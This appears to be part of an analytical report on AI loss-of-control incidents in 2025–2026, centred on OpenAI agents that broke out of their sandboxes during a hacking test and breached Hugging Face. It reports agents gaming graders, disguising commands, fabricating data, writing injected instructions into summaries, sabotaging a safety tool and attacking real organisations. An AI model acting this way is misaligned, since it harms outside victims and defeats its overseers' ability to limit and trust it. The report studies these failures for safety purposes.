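In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more troubling case. An unreleased model used inside the company had disobeyed its instructions by posting to public GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI took the system down for further testing. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that new risks can emerge as AI systems become able to work on longer tasks. Longer tasks may make such breaches more likely, but Ball's remark doesn't explain why this instruction failed. The cause matters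 because, according to thezvi, a developer who keeps patching symptoms without finding the underlying problem is sitting on a "time bomb".

The wording of a limit can also matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a setup mistake leaves the internet available, the claim is false and gives the model no guidance. It may even make real websites look like part of a simulation.

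### Reward hacking learned in training

A system's actions can differ from what its operator intended even when the instruction is good, because the model keeps habits it learned in training. During training, a developer gives the model many practice tasks, called environments, each with software that scores the result. Suppose one task is to write a program that sorts delivery addresses, and the scoring software runs three tests on it. The model can get full marks by writing a program that recognises those three tests and prints the expected answers. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces this kind of action just as it would reinforce writing a program that actually sorts addresses.

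Flawed environments are not rare. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and during that time flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

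Models whose training prompts allowed the cheating misbehaved far less in other ways than models whose prompts strictly forbade it. Anthropic theorizes that a model that cheats with permission learns only to cheat, while one that cheats despite a prohibition also learns to deceive and sabotage.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test closer to the summer's incidents. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then put it in simulated scenarios, some drawing on the Hugging Face breach, in which another language model generated the simulated computers' responses. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

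The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour. Anthropic hypothesises that leftover flaws in training contributed to the real incidents involving its own models. The experiment can't show how large that contribution was, because exposure to the 80 environments was far more concentrated than a production model would normally receive. The company also says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

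Some behaviour in ordinary tasks resembles reward hacking. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names and ID numbers of lakes above a certain size, and the model found the right answer by running code. The instructions called for a citation to a web page, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The citation technically met the requirement, but it didn't let the user check the answer against an independent source, which was the requirement's purpose. The resemblance to reward hacking is strong, but it doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour.

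The case of ROME, an agent model that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training in 2025, is harder to classify. According to Hindustan Times, ROME's agents tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened unauthorised connections to outside machines. The researchers first took firewall alerts for an ordinary security problem, then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's actions in training. They established that no task had included an instruction to mine, and they interpreted the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely in pursuit of reward.

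The interpretation is plausible, but mining would not have raised ROME's score in any obvious way, so this isn't reward hacking of the usual kind. A simpler possibility is that the scoring didn't cover what else the agent did with the computers. Training that rewards only the finished task does not penalize an agent for wasting electricity along the way.

### Goals carried into new conditions

A model can also learn the wrong rule when its training environment is sound and its scoring is correct. Suppose a developer trains a delivery agent on old records in which every "missing" mark was a clerical error, so the right response was always to clear it. The rules "clear false marks" and "clear all marks" would both earn full reward in training. The problem appears only when conditions change, such as at a delivery firm where some parcels really are missing and an agent that behaves according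 to the second rule clears those marks too.

Anthropic found a small example in February 2026 while it was training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic attributes the habit to other training environments whose prompts did mention one. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the notes would have made sense only in those environments. The company went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before it resumed training.

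Larger errors may have a similar origin. Anthropic identified "biased reasoning" as a recurring problem when its models attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that has practised on many simulated companies might well treat a real one as another simulation. That would be a habit carried into new conditions, but the false statements in the test instructions also encouraged the same mistake, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

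### What a memory reset does

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Over a long task, the record of the agent's work outgrows that limit. Many systems then use compaction, in which the agent replaces the record with a summary. The model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

Suppose the dispatcher writes at eight in the morning, "Don't contact the hospital, I'll ring them myself." The instruction is clear, and the agent follows it all morning. By noon the agent has taken 200 steps and its record is too long, so a summary replaces it. The summary lists the orders, the vans and the closed bridge, but not her instruction. At one o'clock the agent emails the hospital about a late delivery because the instruction is no longer in its record.

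A summary can also add instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 of them. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that at least one such instruction changed what happened afterwards. During training, many instances of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote summaries that called for hiding mistakes from the user. IT-Online reports that some included instructions to invent missing historical data without saying so. The model uses the summary as its working record of the task, so it can mistake a false instruction there for part of the task.

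*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. On 17 October, an internal research model in a training run was asked to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When its record grew too long, a summary replaced it. The model then began searching for a script about vehicle expenses, which nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt the system. It wrote scripts that would add a hidden recipient to outgoing email, and in its reasoning it called that recipient "attacker".

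The agent then looked up the original task and noted that it had nothing to do with email. It attributed the mismatch to a quirk of the test environment and continued. In its final message, the agent said that the summary email would now also go to a personal mailbox. It never delivered the fitness document. The scripts did not run, and no email left the system. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case, and the company found eight similar ones in the same training run.

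The summary in this case was accurate and still described the fitness document, so a lost instruction does not explain the change of direction. The timing suggests that the reset was related to the change, but OpenAI has not established how.

OpenAI mainly suspects training data meant to make models resist prompt injection. Such data would presumably contain many examples of planted instructions, and a model might learn to produce them as well as resist them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour "might be rooted" in this training but that it is uncertain. The company removed one dataset but, Cornelißen reports, acknowledged that the dataset could not be the only cause, because models trained without such data had behaved similarly. Anthropic has described Claude Opus 5.5 spontaneously generating prompt injections too, but OpenAI does not think the evidence establishes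 a common cause.

### Persistence after a refusal

Operators want an agent that tries again when a web page fails to load or a program crashes. Training probably strengthens this persistence, because a model that works around a broken tool often completes the task and gets the reward, while one that stops and reports the problem may get none. Anthropic says that cybersecurity tests in particular create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity".

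A fault and a refusal can look much alike in the agent's record. Whether a website is down or denies access, it returns a short message, which the scaffolding passes to the model as text. Trying another route makes sense if the site is down, but may be unauthorized if the site has denied access.

On 23 September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI research agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after being blocked and trying other routes. They had no evidence that it accessed personal information. Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argued in The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* that monitoring should look for this kind of "persistence past a refusal".

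Several of the actions Anthropic described on 9 October began with a tool that didn't work. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public tool for a scientific analysis when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the website and used it, without permission, to run the calculation on the university's server, @IT reports. In another case, an unreleased model that could not open a practice copy of a government form went to the real website and submitted the form there.

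According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию*, Anthropic links these cases to a stable tendency to look for a workaround when a task proves impossible. The test records show this pattern. The company is also revising its training environments so that models are not rewarded for getting around restrictions. Such rewards are a likely cause of the pattern, but these cases alone do not prove it.

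A system that persists with a task can also end up fabricating the result. IT-Online reports that when a user asked an OpenAI model a routine question about earnings in a California county, the model found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without authorisation. It still could not retrieve the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source.

Operators sometimes contribute by giving an agent no way to abandon a task it cannot complete. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own test impossible to complete. It tried eight times to end the test and could not, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked a real organisation's machine. Anthropic said this case concerned it less than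 three similar ones, partly because the model had tried to stop. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable.

A system can also depart from its operators' intentions when the task is possible. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* cites Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 was at times too eager in ordinary computer work and, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

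### Establishing an implied limit afterwards

Several of these cases depend on whether there was a limit that nobody had written down, and usually the operator says afterwards that there was. The best evidence for this comes from before the event. In the case of the delivery agent that cancelled another company's booking with the carrier, an investigator could read the dispatcher's earlier instructions and find out whether the firm's own staff ever cancelled other companies' bookings. If the agent had asked to do so the week before and the dispatcher had refused, the limit was close to explicit.

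If an agent bypasses a lock or fee that a website's owner has put on a page, investigators still have to show that the operator expected its agent to respect that restriction. The company's policy on using other people's data might show whether the operator expected this.

When the documents don't show what the operator intended, investigators can consider what the operator would have said if the agent had asked first. No tester would have approved a false tip in a murder case. The lake data case is less clear, because a user in a hurry might have told the agent to upload the file.

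That test depends on a guess about the operator's answer, so a company can call any embarrassing result "unintended", and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise. Suppose the delivery agent had been cancelling rivals' bookings for months. The firm's managers saw the cancellations in the log, but they liked the punctual deliveries and objected only when a carrier complained. Because they had accepted the practice, they could not credibly claim that it broke an implied limit. Investigators should therefore check how an operator reacted to the same conduct when it was profitable and nobody had complained.

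OpenAI said that its models' actions in the Hugging Face breach were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Others can check this claim only if they know what the tasks were. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that every incident record state the original assignment, the tools the agent had, the action that went beyond the assignment and the evidence for classifying it that way. The record should also separate observed behaviour from theories about what the agent intended.

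A company could still write a flattering record of its own conduct. Independent access is a better safeguard, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its four test incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

A lack of intent does not excuse the operator, because people can foresee results they don't want. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same reasoning failures before these incidents. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim of an agent's attack files a criminal complaint.

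### Why none of this requires wishes or malice

The explanations above don't require a model to want to do harm, and an action can cross a limit whether or not the model has anything like a desire. This applies even to the records that read like stories about a wilful agent, such as those of the model that wrote a false witness statement and the one that prepared to send somebody's email to an "attacker".

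Világgazdaság's *A nagy OpenAI-botrány* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that left messages for one another on outside websites, although their task allowed them only to read. The newspaper says the models were optimising for a goal they had been given, by a means their developers did not want to allow, and had not formed goals of their own.

That is the simplest reading, but nobody can yet rule out a learned goal by inspecting a model's parameters. In the November 2025 experiment, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its true objective was to hack Anthropic's servers, The Decoder reports. Researchers can reasonably call this a goal if doing so helps them predict what the model will do, without supposing that the model feels anything about it.

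Asking the model does not settle the matter either. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 about the machine it had attacked in January, 79% of its answers described a target built for the exercise and 21% described a real machine that was part of the exercise, according to SC Media. Both accounts were wrong, because the machine belonged to an unrelated organisation.

Eurasia Review's article on military systems argues that people can judge whether control has failed without proving that a machine meant to defy anyone. Lemkin's case supports this, since separate databases would have protected his records whatever led the model to generate the command. But a developer who wants the next model to respect a freeze needs to know the cause, and will have to look for it in the training and the logs, because the agent's remark about panicking reveals very little about either.

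## What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented loss of control event so far, because three parties have published detailed accounts of it. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the results of an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the reviewers' data. The reviewers also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

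### The test and its isolation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a target program on a separate machine and names a flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent was clearly instructed to use only the named flaw and told that any other approach would fail.

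To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, which left isolation as the main protection. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But they could all download software packages from the same internal store, which ran on a program called Artifactory, and until early July they all used the same login.

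Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw.

### Warnings from May to early July

Agents had begun misusing the package store two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

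On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced the activity to the test, saw that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. It continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders found the administrator-level compromise only after the crash.

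OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

### The break-in

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet through the rebuilt store. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board there by posting a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

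The agents worked out how to calculate the correct flags within hours, but most did not just submit them. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scoring software would also examine the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not running it, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

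On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its live systems. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running a command on one machine.

OpenAI found that by 13 July the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They had also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. During the intrusion, they broke into a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

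The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why, but suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

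### How the companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When staff then tried to investigate with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines. In the disclosure of 16 July, the company attributed more than 17,000 recorded events to an autonomous agent system. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the system used.

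On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems.

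OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face ended the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI identified the models as the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The August report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

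### What the outside review found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its reasoning, which is the text a model generates before it acts. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

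About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began joined it.

Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, in which the record showed one command or result while something else had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of such disguises and no case of an agent using one to pass off cheating as legitimate work. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases they later noticed.

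The two August reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for the tasks' solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scoring software worked, so that the agents could fool it. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scoring software, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scoring software was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%.

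The researchers did not check these classifications closely, and an agent might want other agents' records for either purpose. Both aims are also forms of reward hacking, so the disagreement matters less than it first appears. Neither report found that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

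More surprisingly, agents often worked for one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the rest. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training that rewarded agents for collaborating through an approved tool.

The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to join what it called malicious activity and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

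The review had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers did not examine whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and could not run the main model themselves.

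Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, which was too many to read themselves. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They say that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and might have misled the researchers without the researchers noticing.

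OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review. The researchers state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that some drafting decisions were affected by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but that they stand by their findings. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during those days in July, but much weaker evidence of what caused it.

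### Which part was uninstructed?

OpenAI had told the agents to attack computer systems, so hacking alone does not make the event a loss of control. Suppose a bank hires a locksmith to find out whether he can open a particular safe by a particular method. His permission to break into the safe does not allow him to break into the examiner's office to find out how she will mark the test.

Similarly, an agent that attacked its assigned target through the named flaw was following instructions. Nearly everything else the agents did was uninstructed: they exchanged messages with other agents, took over the package store, went onto the internet, used strangers' credentials, entered the systems of Hugging Face and Modal's customer, and disguised commands. These actions broke a written rule about how to solve the task and defeated network controls that OpenAI had built to isolate the agents.

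Many agents were carrying out assignments from other agents, which complicates the classification. A single agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed some of them on. Wijk and colleagues note that the recipients may have taken these messages for instructions. But the senders were neither the operator nor an outside attacker, so the actions still count as uninstructed under the US agencies' definition of a control incident. If messages between a company's own agents counted as instructions, a large enough group of agents could authorise itself to do anything.

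### Which abilities did OpenAI lose?

OpenAI most clearly lost the ability to limit the agents. The rebuild of 6 July restored that ability for less than two days. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI did not close off their access until 20 July, when it blocked outbound connections from its research sandboxes and then removed the package store from that environment. The July lapse lasted more than twelve days. Hugging Face's lapse was shorter. According to its technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew about it.

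OpenAI also failed to direct the agents. It wanted to measure their hacking skill, but they pursued a passing score by any route they could find. Nobody gave them new instructions during the attack, so it is unknown whether they would have obeyed. OpenAI did not regain the ability to direct the main model. It stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July and is changing how it trains later ones.

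In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' coding agents use. The models' attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. If that result holds up, better instructions might have prevented much of the behaviour, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards.

It is less clear whether OpenAI lost the ability to stop the agents. It probably could have ended their runs at any time, and its report describes no agent resisting shutdown. However, the people who could have stopped the runs did not know about the attack while it was happening. The UN scientific panel's test is whether people can count on being able to stop a system, and OpenAI could not count on that when it did not know there was a reason to stop the agents.

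OpenAI's security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Ending a run did not remove what it had left behind. That same day, agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut down the last known copy from the main model's family on 29 July.

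Both companies rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, which repaired much of the damage to their systems. But private code and data had also been copied, and the companies could at most delete the copies they found.

### Did OpenAI lose control of its own infrastructure?

Stuart Russell has claimed that OpenAI lost control of much of its computing infrastructure. The evidence comes mainly from the events of 19 July, which OpenAI describes separately because they played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

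On that day, agents escaped from their restricted environment onto the underlying machine and moved through the systems connected to it. They gained the highest level of access to a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its security. They also created network connections that could have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. According to OpenAI's timeline, all of the most serious steps came after the 12:03 alert.

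These facts support the claim that OpenAI lost control of some important research infrastructure, but not the word "much", because the report does not give the share of the company's systems that the agents could reach. OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The agents shared control of the infrastructure with OpenAI, whose staff could still use it and, within hours, deleted the agents' accounts and began rebuilding the cluster.

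Russell might reply that an intruder who can read a company's secrets could do much more than it has done so far, which is a fair point about what could have happened. Outsiders cannot determine how far the access extended, because METR and Redwood did not examine this part of the incident and the published account is OpenAI's own.

### Was it chiefly a security failure?

Some of the evidence suggests that the agents did what hacking tools do, and that the failure was OpenAI's for running a dangerous test in a poorly secured environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. It had seen agents reach the internet in May, and in July it restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package store. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted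 its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. The comparison is useful for thinking about responsibility, since a person who releases something harmful by accident may still have to answer for it. It is less useful for explaining what happened, because Robert Morris wrote the code that made his worm spread, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote a plan to enter Hugging Face.

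Weak security let the agents out of their sandboxes but does not explain why they tried to leave. An ordinary program with the same gap in its sandbox would have stayed inside. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment increased during training, and that some were rewarded. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. With better isolation, the agents would probably have stayed in their sandboxes and still tried to cheat.

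OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may be rare across the industry, but OpenAI had some reason to expect it. Its staff had seen agents send such messages during the same test two weeks before the attack, and had discovered the break-in to the store six days before the attack. The incident was both a security failure and a loss of control event. The US agencies' definition allows for both because it includes agents that exploit weaknesses people have left open.

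People also disagree about whether to call it an accident. Willison (2026) uses the word "accidental" in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). "Accident" reasonably describes OpenAI's role, since the company did not mean to attack anyone, but it is a poor description of the agents' conduct. They spent days planning and dividing up the work, and one of them labelled a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

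## Does an event count if it happens in a test or is stopped in time?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but they entered a real company's systems, so few people would dispute that the event counts. It is harder to classify cases where an agent attacks a target that exists only in a simulation, attacks a real company after its operator has told it that everything around it is simulated, or breaks in but stops by itself before doing any damage. The US agencies' definition covers incidents during testing, so happening in a test doesn't rule an event out. It matters more whether the agent's actions reached anything outside the test, and what the operator had told it.

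### Attacks inside a closed simulation

In independent evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It also created fake identities, according to the security vendor Socket's article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install, so one success can reach many victims. These attacks had no victims because they were simulated.

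In Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI says that Astra is stronger than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". According to Socket, OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, which do appear in the system card. Those findings may be compatible with OpenAI's results, because a model can keep to its target in one set of tasks and leave it in another.

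Astra's simulated attacks are evidence of what the model might do elsewhere. But they had no real target, so they aren't loss of control events, just as a crash test isn't a road accident. They aren't near-misses either, since nobody outside the simulation was at risk. That would change if an agent found a way out, even if it didn't use it.

Tests like this could overstate what Astra would do to real people, because a model that believes its targets are fake may do things it would otherwise avoid. But in July 2026, a different model tried the same kind of attack on a real software project.

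### Real companies in a supposed simulation

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from four companies broke into real organisations during tests built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that assesses models for security risks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the main scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get access to sensitive data. Irregular's engineers did not notice that the company's made-up name matched a real internet domain, and internet access was on by mistake. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain instead of the simulated one.

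Accounts of who made the mistake differ slightly. Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) instead describes a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says either could have caught it by checking the network connections or reading the logs more thoroughly.

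Anthropic found its cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In six runs, which made up three incidents, the models had reached real organisations. Anthropic had told the models in every case that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It had set no limits on where they could look for the hidden flag. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models in Irregular's tests were also wrongly told they had no internet access.

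Google gave Gemini the goal of obtaining information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Less is known about what Meta instructed its model to do. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) said on NPR that the systems "were told to hack something" and called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

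| Model | What it reached | What it did once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, then more systems at a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it wasn't, and continued |
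| An internal Anthropic research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |
| Google's Gemini (version undisclosed) | Services belonging to three companies | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |
| Meta's Muse Spark | One unnamed company, where it reportedly changed an internal system | Not stated |
| An OpenAI model | A real website, and credentials that it used to operate the site | Not stated |

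Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a model can notice the truth and then reason its way to a false conclusion. It planned to publish a malicious package on a public registry from which programmers install software. It noted early on that this would be a real attack on the real internet and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was still in a simulation and never revisited that conclusion. Part of its evidence was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.

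To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which it thought required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for a number. Anthropic says that going to these lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. The package was online for about an hour before the registry's own security system removed it.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude, saying that Claude did not stop when it realised the companies were real. That is true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's research model ended its attack after working out that its target had no connection with the exercise. By then the model had already broken in, and Anthropic says it went further than the company would want.

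The research model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic sees a pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". Three incidents in three different scenarios are weak evidence of a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges. Outsiders also have to rely on Google's statement that Gemini stopped, and Google says the Gemini model involved wasn't its latest.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

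The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its July tests, whereas in Irregular's tests it had been left on by mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute did this so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the most that the models could do.

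AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

These runs were not independent, so the fractions are poor estimates of how often either model would act this way. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

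That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one to approve the change, using several invented identities. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

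On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the intended scope. The mistake doesn't explain all of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, because it hadn't thought models with safety training needed such instructions.

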